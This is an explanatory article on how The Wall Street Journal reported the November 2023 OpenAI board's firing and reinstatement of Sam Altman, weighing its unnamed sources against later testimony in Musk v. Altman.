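# The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the OpenAI board crisis

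## OpenAI, the firing and the Journal's reporters

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He got the job back four days later. In its statement on the firing, OpenAI (2023) gave only one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and did not give an example.

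Much of what the public later learned came from reporters, and a good deal of it from those at The Wall Street Journal ("the Journal"), a US newspaper owned by News Corp. Journal reporters covered the crisis as it happened, kept reconstructing it for the next sixteen months, and investigated Altman's private investments. In spring 2026, witnesses testified in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought over its change from nonprofit to for-profit. Readers can therefore compare some of the reporting with sworn testimony, which is unusual for stories that rely so heavily on unnamed sources.

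### A nonprofit in charge of a business

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that reasons at least as well as a person, for the benefit of humanity rather than a company's shareholders. The most promising technical approach turned out to need vast computing power, which would cost billions of dollars. In 2019 Altman created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit kept control of it.

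By November 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*, a report from the weekend of the firing, put Microsoft's share of the for-profit arm at 49% and the arm's value at nearly $30 billion. A share sale then under way would have roughly tripled that value. OpenAI had promised Microsoft and its other backers a share of the profits but had given them no vote. The nonprofit board ran the whole organisation, and its duty was to the mission, "even if that means wiping out its investors" (Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin, 2023, *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI*).

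Unlike most founders who run technology companies, Altman had no direct equity in his, though his holdings in other companies later drew news coverage. He also didn't answer to a board full of investors' representatives. OpenAI's bylaws let only a minority of directors hold a financial stake, and the independent directors held none. Altman often pointed out that the board could fire him. Around the time it did, he told friends it was ridiculous that the big shareholders had no say, according to people who spoke to the Journal.

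Six people sat on the nonprofit board that November. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company. The other three, the independent directors, were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and adjunct scientist at the Rand Corp., a policy research group; and Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

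The board had begun the year with nine members. The day after the firing, Loeber pieced together the changes from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in OpenAI, left in January, though this became public only in March. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, resigned on 23 March. Will Hurd, a former Texas congressman, resigned on 13 July to run for president. Nobody replaced them, which a commenter under Loeber's timeline, citing coverage in the Journal and The New York Times, blamed on a stalemate among the remaining directors.

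Because of those empty seats, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever had four of the six votes, a majority, when they removed Altman. On the old board of nine, the same four would have been one vote short, assuming a simple majority was enough. The three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote, since three out of six is only a tie.

Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. The four directors who voted for it would still have had a majority on a board of seven, but they also relied on secrecy, and one more friend of Altman's on the board might have warned him. The four met without Brockman and gave Microsoft only minutes' notice. The Journal's career profile of Altman, *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* (2023), attributed the secrecy to the directors' nervousness about his influence in Silicon Valley.

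It is less clear that all three would have been Altman's allies. Hoffman was the likeliest, since he had been a key backer of the plan to create the for-profit arm, but Altman seems to have pushed him out. Hoffman said publicly that he was leaving to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded a rival chatbot company, Inflection AI. But people familiar with the situation said in Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) that Altman had asked him to go and was adamant about it. Zilis worked for Musk, who had fallen out with Altman and left OpenAI in 2018. Still, the Journal's reporters concluded that the departures left a board "tipped toward academics and outsiders less loyal to Altman and his vision".

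Loeber also doubted that the independent directors were fully independent. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chat platform that partly relied on OpenAI's technology and partly competed with the company. Toner and McCauley both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Loeber considered ideological, though one of his readers objected to that label. He did not accuse anyone of voting out of self-interest.

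### From the firing to the return

The four directors fired Altman by video call at noon on Friday 17 November, removed Brockman from the board at 12:19 p.m. and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman then quit. On Saturday, executives met at Altman's house to plan his return. Talks with the board continued through Sunday and ended when it appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new AI unit to lead. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed the employee letter, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. OpenAI announced his return on the evening of Tuesday 21 November. Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that his return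 became official on 29 November, when OpenAI also confirmed a new three-member board. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

### The reporters and what they published

Three Journal reporters did most of this reporting. Keach Hagey writes about media and technology companies, and Berber Jin writes about startups and their investors. They had profiled Altman together earlier in 2023. Deepa Seetharaman covered artificial intelligence from San Francisco. Before that, she was the paper's lead reporter on Facebook and wrote about subjects including Instagram's effect on teenage girls. Her prizes include a George Polk Award for business reporting.

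Colleagues joined them on particular stories. Tom Dotan, who had written with Seetharaman about Microsoft's awkward partnership with OpenAI, contributed to the crisis coverage and later to the investigation of Altman's investments. Robert McMillan worked with Seetharaman on an article about effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose adherents fund efforts to avert catastrophes, including those AI might cause. Meghan Bobrowsky and Seetharaman interviewed Toner. Kate Clark wrote with Jin about Altman's conflicts of interest.

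The main pieces, in date order:

- **18–19 November 2023:** *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*, by Hagey, Jin and Seetharaman, with Dotan, on the investors' campaign to reverse the firing.
- **20–21 November 2023:** *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI*, by Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin, a reconstruction from before Altman's return; a later headline has "Showdown at OpenAI".
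- **22 November 2023:** *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, by McMillan and Seetharaman, on effective altruism and the crisis.
- **7 December 2023:** *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, by Bobrowsky and Seetharaman, the Toner interview.
- **December 2023:** *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, by Seetharaman and colleagues, on Altman's career at three organisations.
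- **Early 2024:** The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial*, a four-part podcast on OpenAI's history, with Kate Linebaugh as host; the last episode covers the firing.
- **June 2024:** *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, by Jin, Dotan and Hagey.
- **March 2025:** *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, an excerpt from Hagey's book.
- **16 April 2026:** *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line Between OpenAI's Interests and His Own*, by Jin and Clark.

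Hagey's book, *The Optimist*, is a biography of Altman published in May 2025. According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, the excerpt draws on dozens of interviews with insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, called the excerpt by far the best-researched and most complete account of the episode in *OpenAI #12*. He was not a neutral judge, because he had published his own version of events in 2023 and thought the excerpt supported it.

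Seetharaman had left the Journal by the time Jin and Clark's article appeared. Roush (2025), in *WSJ tech reporter Seetharaman departing*, reported on 30 April 2025 that she was leaving after a decade. She returned to Reuters, where she had started her career. The exact date is not public, but she had probably moved by January 2026, when she briefed journalists for the National Press Foundation, which describes her as a Reuters technology correspondent. She had certainly moved by 4 May 2026, when Reuters published her article about Brockman's stake in OpenAI and his financial ties to Altman. A letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026) cites both that article and Jin and Clark's.

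### Reading the unnamed sources

Most of the people who explained the firing to the Journal did so anonymously. Usually the reporter, and often an editor, knows who the source is, and the source agrees to a description that is accurate but too vague to identify anyone. Readers know the source only by that description, so its wording matters.

"People familiar with the matter" is the least specific attribution. It could include an executive who was in the room, a lawyer, an investor, or a friend who heard about it the next day. Readers learn only that there was more than one source.

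Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin used a narrower attribution, "people familiar with the board's thinking", when they reported that directors had come to feel they must double-check nearly everything Altman told them. Only the directors could know that first-hand, so the information must have started with one of them, though it may have reached the Journal through an adviser or confidant. A reader can infer that this is the board's side of the story, but not that a director spoke to the Journal or that anyone had checked whether the distrust was fair.

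The same article reported one of the most damaging details about the board, which was its admission that Altman had been so deft that it could not give a single specific example. The Journal attributed this to "the people familiar with the executives". This account of a heated call may well be accurate, but it came from the camp of the executives who were arguing with the directors and wanted Altman back.

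The career profile uses a similar phrase for Altman's side. Senior employees at Loopt, his first startup, had twice urged its board to fire him, and "people familiar with his thinking" told the Journal that he did not recall complaints beyond the normal annual review. This is in effect a denial from Altman, but it is not attributed to him. By contrast, when the Journal reported Altman's anger at the board during the weekend of the firing, it cited people "who heard his remarks". They are better sources for what he said than people described only as familiar with his thinking.

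The reporters spoke to "more than a dozen insiders" for the November reconstruction and to dozens of people for the profile, but those totals describe whole articles, and a given sentence may rest on two people. Readers also can't add up sources across articles or newspapers, because the same person may be talking to several reporters. The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) also relied on people "familiar with the board's thinking", who asked for anonymity because the conversations were private. They may or may not be the Journal's sources. Sources are also hard to tell apart within the Journal's own work. In the profile, one person compares Altman's minor untruths at Loopt to paper cuts, and in *Artificial*, Seetharaman says someone had described the OpenAI board's misgivings to her in the same way. Two people may have independently made the same comparison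 about two companies more than a decade apart, or one person's phrase may have spread.

Some people spoke on the record, though they tended to say less. Toner told the Journal that the firing was meant to strengthen OpenAI and its ability to pursue its mission, but, as Fortune (2023) noted, she would not discuss the specific incident behind it. On the podcast, she answered several questions with "pass". Sutskever's lawyer, Alex Weingarten, said some accounts of his client's actions were inaccurate but did not identify which ones.

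### News Corp's licence with OpenAI

On 22 May 2024, six months after the crisis, the Journal's owner, News Corp, announced a multiyear licence with OpenAI. It lets OpenAI use current and archived articles from News Corp's main titles, including the Journal, to train its models and answer users' questions. The companies would not discuss the deal's length or value, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center.

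The best public estimate of the licence's value comes from the Journal, which News Corp owns. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). That sum includes credits for using OpenAI's technology as well as cash (The Japan Times, 2024).

Since then, Journal articles about OpenAI have commonly disclosed the partnership. The licence gives News Corp a financial interest in OpenAI, but no evidence has emerged that it affected the reporting. All the 2023 articles came out before the deal. The Journal published its investigation of Altman's investments within weeks of the deal, and Hagey's excerpt and the article on Altman's conflicts of interest followed during the reported five-year term.

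## What the Journal reported during the crisis

The Journal's report from the weekend of the firing gave two different explanations for it. The Journal wrote that it could not determine the exact reason, but that tension had been building for weeks over how fast OpenAI was expanding its commercial products. Some directors felt this violated the company's charter, which committed it to developing safe AI. The Journal did not attribute that claim to any source, named or unnamed.

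On Sunday 19 November, a person familiar with the board told the Journal that the official explanation for the firing, Altman's lack of candour, was correct. The person said that no particular incident had prompted the firing and that the board had increasingly lost trust in Altman over his communications with it, but declined to give examples.

On Saturday morning, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had given staff a gentler explanation than the board's statement, which had blamed Altman. He said the firing resulted from a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", and not from malfeasance or anything to do with finances, safety or security.

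By the time Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin published their reconstruction a day or two later, the directors' case against Altman rested entirely on his candour. In *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI*, people familiar with the board's thinking said that the distrust that led the directors to double-check Altman had built up slowly. The directors also worried about his growing list of outside AI ventures because they did not know how those ventures might use OpenAI's technology. The board had meanwhile rejected the commercial explanation in a memo to staff on Sunday night, in which it denied that product safety, security, finances or the pace of development had anything to do with the decision and called it "a governance issue".

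The directors' story has stayed much the same since. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner, in video testimony at the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026, described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". That is close to what the Journal's source said on the first Sunday. The similarity is good evidence that the directors did not invent the explanation later, but it may not be independent confirmation, since the source could have been Toner or someone she had talked to.

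### Forty minutes without an example

OpenAI's executives complained that nobody would tell them what Altman had done. On the Friday of the firing, the board gave them a packet of talking points that added nothing to its public statement. Murati and Sutskever then held a staff meeting at 2 p.m., where many of the questions were some version of "what did Sam do?" When one employee asked whether they would ever find out, Sutskever said no.

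After the meeting, a member of the executive team told Sutskever that this was unacceptable and demanded a video call with the other directors. For about 40 minutes, the executives pressed the directors for specific examples of Altman's lack of candour. The directors refused to give any, citing legal reasons. Some executives replied that regulators and law-enforcement agencies, including the US attorney's office in Manhattan, were already asking them about the allegation, so the truth would come out anyway.

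The directors consulted their lawyer and came back a few hours later, still without specifics. They would say only that Altman wasn't candid, often got his way and had been too deft for them to give an example. The executives asked for examples in writing.

Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin seem to have got most of this from the executives' side. The detail about the US attorney needs care because the reporters established only that executives told the board about such questions, during an argument in which sounding alarming helped their case. They did not report that prosecutors had confirmed making inquiries or that Altman was suspected of a crime.

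The directors' admission is also hard to take literally. They already had Sutskever's 52-page memo of complaints, with screenshots that came mostly or entirely from Murati, so they had examples and chose not to share them. Legal caution may fully explain that choice, though Sutskever later testified that he had worried about the memo leaking.

In a May 2024 interview that Quartz covered, Toner gave another reason why single examples were of little use. She said that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any one case, and that it took years of such cases for the four directors to stop believing him. If so, any example the directors gave on the Friday call would probably have sounded trivial to the angry executives, but giving none left the executives to conclude that the directors had none.

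### Toner's paper and effective altruism

Altman blamed himself for managing the board badly and felt that people too concerned with safety and influenced by effective altruism had taken it over.

Toner and McCauley did have connections to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making group that effective altruists helped shape, and it funded her research centre at Georgetown. In 2021 she took over the board seat of Holden Karnofsky, her former manager at Open Philanthropy, whose wife co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic. McCauley had ties to organisations that promote the movement. The movement's reputation was poor that autumn because a jury had just convicted its most famous adherent, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

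Two days before the firing, in a Slack channel that included Sutskever, OpenAI's leaders discussed their fear that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". One senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", meaning distance itself further from the movement.

The day after OpenAI announced Altman's return, the Journal gave this explanation its own article, *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023). The article described a movement that had divided employees and executives at AI companies. Its adherents think AI could bring a golden age if developed carefully and catastrophe if not. The subheading went further than the board ever did by presenting Altman's firing as a sign of the movement's influence and of its view that AI development must slow down, and his return as a sign of the movement's limits.

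The best evidence for a dispute about safety is a paper that Toner co-wrote in October 2023. She and her co-authors wrote that the launch of ChatGPT had led big technology companies to rush out AI products. They argued that Anthropic, by contrast, had shown its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" by holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar.

Altman confronted Toner and told her that she had harmed the company. Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased things better, and that she had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider audience. Sutskever, who voted with Toner to fire Altman a month after the paper came out, had also objected to it. He testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and that at one point he had supported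 removing Toner or asking her to leave.

Altman then approached other directors one by one and tried to persuade each of them to fire Toner, according to people familiar with the situation. After interviewing Toner, Bobrowsky (2023) reported in *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* that some directors later compared notes and concluded that he had misled one of them into thinking that another wanted Toner out. The New Yorker had already reported parts of this. The dispute had begun over what a director could publish about safety, but it gave the directors another reason to doubt Altman's honesty. During the crisis he offered to apologise to Toner for his behaviour, but he returned to the company without doing so.

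In the interview, Toner said the board had fired Altman over trust, not safety. She and those who wrote the Sunday memo had obvious reasons to say so, since a board that admitted to slowing the company down on principle would have had even less chance of keeping its staff. But the denial is fairly credible. The directors needed all four votes, and neither the November reconstruction nor Bobrowsky's article links D'Angelo to effective altruism.

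Safety probably mattered in a less direct way. Toner argued that dismissing a chief executive the board couldn't trust was consistent with its duty to ensure that AI systems are built responsibly. On that view, the directors could dismiss Altman because they couldn't believe what he told them about OpenAI's products, even if they didn't object to any particular one.

Effective altruism may do more to explain how people reacted to the firing than why the board fired Altman. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor and one of Altman's most prominent backers, published an essay during the crisis attacking the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", which he said could have delayed AI's benefits to the world. But Toner, one of the directors, had been distancing herself from the movement in recent years.

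### "Consistent with the mission"

One remark by Toner did more than her paper to make the board look indifferent to the company's survival. Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin reported that executives pushing for Altman's return warned the directors over the weekend that their actions could cause OpenAI to collapse, and that Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." The reporters put the exchange near the top of their article but gave no source for it and included no explanation from her.

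When she spoke to the Journal in December, Toner did not dispute the words. She said she had been answering an OpenAI lawyer, who had told the directors that they would breach their fiduciary duties (their legal obligations to the organisation) if the company fell apart, and that it would be illegal not to resign at once. She took this as an "intimidation tactic". OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission, so the lawyer's point was weaker than it would have been at most companies. Toner told Bobrowsky that the company did not, by definition, have to exist for AGI to benefit humanity. She added that the directors had all worked hard to keep it going.

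Sutskever gave his version in the 2025 deposition. He remembered the executive team telling the board in a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at the time his own answer was "definitely" no.

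So Toner almost certainly made the remark, and the main disagreement is over whom she was answering. Both versions could be true if the lawyer was in the meeting with the executives, and Bobrowsky did report that some executives in the room were startled. In either case, Toner was rebutting an argument that the directors had to give in, not proposing to close the company.

She was, however, willing to consider a merger. At the trial, she testified that the board had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Sutskever testified that he had been very unhappy about the idea and that Toner had seemed the most supportive director. The talks were extremely brief, and he recalled Anthropic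 raising practical obstacles. Executives who knew of the talks would have had more reason to hear the remark as a threat, even though a merger isn't a collapse.

### The employee letter

By Sunday evening, about 200 people were waiting in OpenAI's offices for news that Altman was coming back. They streamed out when the board chose Shear instead. When Shear called a staff meeting, several employees responded on Slack with middle-finger emojis, and fewer than a dozen people came.

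That night employees wrote their letter threatening to quit. Besides Altman's return and the board's resignation, they demanded Brockman's reinstatement and new independent directors such as Hurd, the former congressman, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. By the end of Monday just over 90% of employees had signed. *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* later cited an OpenAI spokeswoman's figure of over 95%, which would mean at least about 730 employees.

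The scale of the revolt surprised the directors, according to people familiar with the matter. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Loyalty to Altman was clearly one motive, but money may have been another. The crisis had put OpenAI's share sale on hold, so employees with equity stood to lose a good deal if the company collapsed. Some executives also objected to how the board had acted. Murati testified that she wanted Altman back because the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted", Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge.

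Sutskever's signature was the most surprising, because he had told Altman he was fired. The Journal's reconstruction describes Anna Brockman, Greg Brockman's wife, crying in the office lobby on Sunday night and pleading with Sutskever to reconsider. He had officiated at the couple's civil wedding in the same offices in 2019. Soon afterwards he signed, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company.

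In May 2026 he testified that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. He could have wanted Altman back for that reason even if every complaint in the memo was true, although his reversal sounds like he had decided he was wrong about Altman. In his earlier deposition, he said he had not been concerned about losing his own OpenAI equity that weekend. The plea in the lobby may also have moved him, but the Journal's account shows only that his reversal came after it.

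### Microsoft's two plans

The letter was a credible threat because Microsoft had offered jobs to the people who signed it. On Friday, the board had given Microsoft only minutes' notice of the firing. Hours later that day, Altman spoke by phone with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. They discussed ways to reverse the decision and, if that failed, a plan for Altman to bring a group of top researchers to a new division at Microsoft.

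Microsoft had reason to move quickly because Altman was telling friends that he might start a company with Brockman and hire dozens of OpenAI employees. According to Field and Lopatto, Nadella said at the trial that the prospect of a new company was "very concerning" and that he had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". California Insider reported his testimony that he had offered a project to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left, to prevent OpenAI's complete collapse.

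Over the weekend Microsoft joined Thrive Capital, OpenAI's second-largest shareholder, in trying to get Altman reinstated. The investors had no votes, but they had other leverage. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a Forbes report that some of them planned to team up with Microsoft and threaten lawsuits and the loss of computing resources.

The board gave Microsoft no warning before it appointed Shear, but Nadella had the fallback ready and announced it. By the time the Journal published its reconstruction, Microsoft had prepared a floor of LinkedIn's San Francisco office with laptops and clusters of GPUs, the chips that power AI, but no OpenAI employees had moved in. A person familiar with Nadella's thinking said Microsoft still preferred that Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. On Monday evening, Nadella left that possibility open on CNBC and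 called for a new governance structure.

These plans were compatible. Microsoft would keep access to the people it needed whether or not Altman returned, and the more seriously employees took the fallback, the harder it became for the board to hold out. Nadella also told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He testified that he was reassuring people who feared everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared, and that he meant Microsoft's computing power, its products and its access to OpenAI's models through software. Robertson and colleagues reported that Zilis, the former director, took the remark as a claim of complete control and found it "terrifying".

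### How Altman got back

A deal had looked close well before the letter. On Saturday, The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and restore Altman, but had then wavered and let a 5 p.m. deadline pass. Altman, Brockman and the executive team spent Sunday negotiating at the office. Both sides accepted Taylor as a new director but still disagreed about whether Altman would be chief executive again. Altman also wanted the existing directors to leave.

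The reconstruction appeared while the talks were still going on. The Journal's December profile, *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets*, added details about the role of Altman's friends, especially Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb. Altman texted him within minutes of the firing ("So brutal"), and they soon spoke on a video call with Brockman. When Chesky asked why it had happened, Altman guessed that the reason might be the dispute with Toner or complaints from Sutskever. Both were good guesses, which casts some doubt on his defenders' claims that the firing baffled them.

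Once Chesky was satisfied that the matter wasn't criminal, he called Nadella and told him that Altman had "the support of the Valley". He and Ron Conway, an early investor in Google and Facebook, joined a small group that advised Altman and made calls to negotiate with the board.

The board's choice of Shear turned out to help Altman. Shear favoured slower AI development, so he might have seemed a safe choice to the directors, but he was also an ally and mentor of Chesky's. The two men helped make Altman's return possible. The profile does not explain how they did it or what persuaded the directors to agree.

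Altman got his job back in the settlement, but not everything he had asked for. Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board. The Journal called Summers a "surprise pick to mend fences" in a headline. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at that point. Bobrowsky noted that the new directors seemed more traditionally business-minded than those they replaced, and that the board no longer included any women. Taylor and Summers then commissioned the WilmerHale review of Altman's performance as chief executive and the old board's reasons for firing him.

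## The later case that Altman misled colleagues, and the sworn testimony

In November 2023 the directors would not give OpenAI's executives a single example of Altman's dishonesty, but the Journal later published many. Its profile of Altman on 24 December 2023 traced complaints about his honesty back to his first company, and the excerpt from Hagey's book on 28 March 2025 explained where much of the directors' evidence had come from. Several of the people who provided that evidence have since testified under oath. They confirmed much of the Journal's reporting, but Sutskever admitted that he had checked almost none of the claims he passed to the directors.

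### Complaints at three organisations

*Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* reported that Altman had lost the confidence of senior people at each of the three organisations he had run, and had come out more powerful each time.

The first was Loopt, a location-sharing app that he left Stanford to build. Senior employees twice asked its board to fire him, complaining of "deceptive and chaotic behavior". They also disliked his side projects, and at one point he moved engineers onto a gay dating app. Some threatened to leave unless he went. The board, with support from the venture-capital firm Sequoia, kept him until Loopt's sale in 2012. Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's former chief operating officer, said on the record that something Altman imagined to be true "sort of becomes true in his head". He considered this an extraordinary trait in an ambitious entrepreneur, but one that might lead a person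 to stretch. Jacobstein was describing someone who believes his own exaggerations, which is not quite the same as lying.

Altman took over Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups, in 2014. By early 2018 he was rarely at its headquarters. Partners alleged that he had put personal projects, including OpenAI, ahead of his job, and the firm's leaders asked him to resign. He stepped down as president in March 2019. He had proposed becoming chairman to smooth his exit, and he announced the move on the firm's website although the partners had never agreed to it. The announcement later disappeared from the post.

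Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, objected to the word "fired". He said that if anyone had fired Altman, it was his wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, but that the word was wrong "because he agreed immediately". Livingston said Graham was correct, and neither of them denied that Altman left because she wanted him to.

In early October 2023, Sutskever recommended to some fellow OpenAI directors that they fire Altman, citing roughly 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. Sutskever was also aggrieved that Altman had just promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, to director of research. He told the directors that this fitted Altman's habit of promising the same responsibilities to two people. The independent directors heard similar concerns from other senior executives, some of whom were thinking of leaving.

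McCauley had already disagreed with Altman over access to staff. During the pandemic he told her that he needed to know when directors spoke to employees, and some on the board saw this as an attempt to limit their power. The profile also repeated the Journal's earlier report that Altman had given one director the false impression that another wanted Toner removed.

### OpenAI's reply and the WilmerHale review

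An OpenAI spokeswoman responded to the profile by saying that the senior leadership team had been "unanimous" in asking for Altman's return and that the staff's backing showed he was "an effective CEO". This does not answer the charge, since an effective and popular chief executive can still mislead his board. The leadership team included Murati, whose part in the evidence against him was not yet public.

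Sutskever's lawyer, Alex Weingarten, complained of unspecified inaccuracies. He also said that Sutskever took responsibility for his part in the board's actions and believed Altman was the right person to lead OpenAI. But he did not withdraw any of the 20 examples.

OpenAI published a summary of the WilmerHale review on 8 March 2024. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reported that the firm's lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents. They concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety, finances or the pace of development. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted hastily, "without a full inquiry" and without giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. It concluded that the directors had "broad discretion" to fire him, but that "his conduct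 did not mandate removal".

That is only a limited defence of Altman, because a board can fire a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it. The summary contains no finding on whether he misled anyone and, as Gerut pointed out, no explanation of what caused the loss of trust.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that WilmerHale had produced no written report and had only briefed Taylor and Summers orally, so outsiders cannot read its findings. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the magazine's investigation. Investigators did not contact some key figures at first, though Sutskever later testified that they had interviewed him.

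### What Hagey's excerpt added

The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Murati had taken concerns about Altman to the board in the weeks before the firing, as Isaac (2024) announced on Twitter. A year later, Hagey's excerpt gave a much fuller account of her role.

Zvi Mowshowitz listed the main claims in the Journal's reporting. Murati complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she told him she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. Screenshots from her Slack account backed up many of Sutskever's examples. The directors were counting on her support, and they stayed quiet about their reasons for firing Altman largely to protect her.

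This helps to explain the directors' silence, since many of their examples would have pointed to Murati as the source. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a short account of the excerpt, Murati and other executives said that weekend that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. Murati had largely supplied that explanation herself, which makes her demand rather strange.

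Hagey also reported that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. One of the independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it, Windows Central reported.

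The complaint about the approvals is stronger evidence of dishonesty than the one about the India test, because Altman said something untrue about the approvals. Microsoft ran the India test, and Altman's fault was not telling the directors. He had also not told them that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

Finally, the excerpt named the directors in the dispute over Toner. Altman had told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave because of her paper, but McCauley had not said that.

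### Sutskever under oath

Musk's lawyers introduced the excerpt as Exhibit 20 at Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025. Sutskever said he was not familiar with the article, had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had. Her account of what he was thinking must therefore have come from other people or from documents, so his answers are a useful test of it.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, read Sutskever two sentences. He confirmed the first, which described him as waiting for a moment when the board's dynamics would allow Altman's replacement. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which the departures of early 2023 had produced. The second sentence said the staff's reaction astounded him because he had expected them to cheer. Sutskever corrected this, saying he hadn't expected them to feel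 strongly either way. Hagey's source seems to have been right that he misjudged the staff but to have exaggerated how badly.

Sutskever's 52-page memo was Exhibit 19. He testified that the independent directors had asked him to prepare it, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked if he had screenshots. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to fire him. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would make the directors' discussions "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which may be why The New Yorker described about 70 pages of memos, not 52.

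Sutskever knew some of it firsthand. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he considered this lying. The Journal's profile had reported the same dispute two years earlier.

Much of the rest came from Murati. Eddy took him through the memo and asked whether he had spoken to the people it mentioned, such as Jason Kwon, whom the memo called OpenAI's general counsel, and Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati. He had not, and when she asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. The memo had suggested that the directors talk to several people themselves, but he did not know whether they did. He called the whole process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

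These admissions weaken the memo as evidence without showing that it was wrong. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. He told her he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

It is hard to say whether Sutskever had more reason to help OpenAI or to hurt it. He still had a financial stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, which gave him some reason to avoid damaging it. But he had also founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence.

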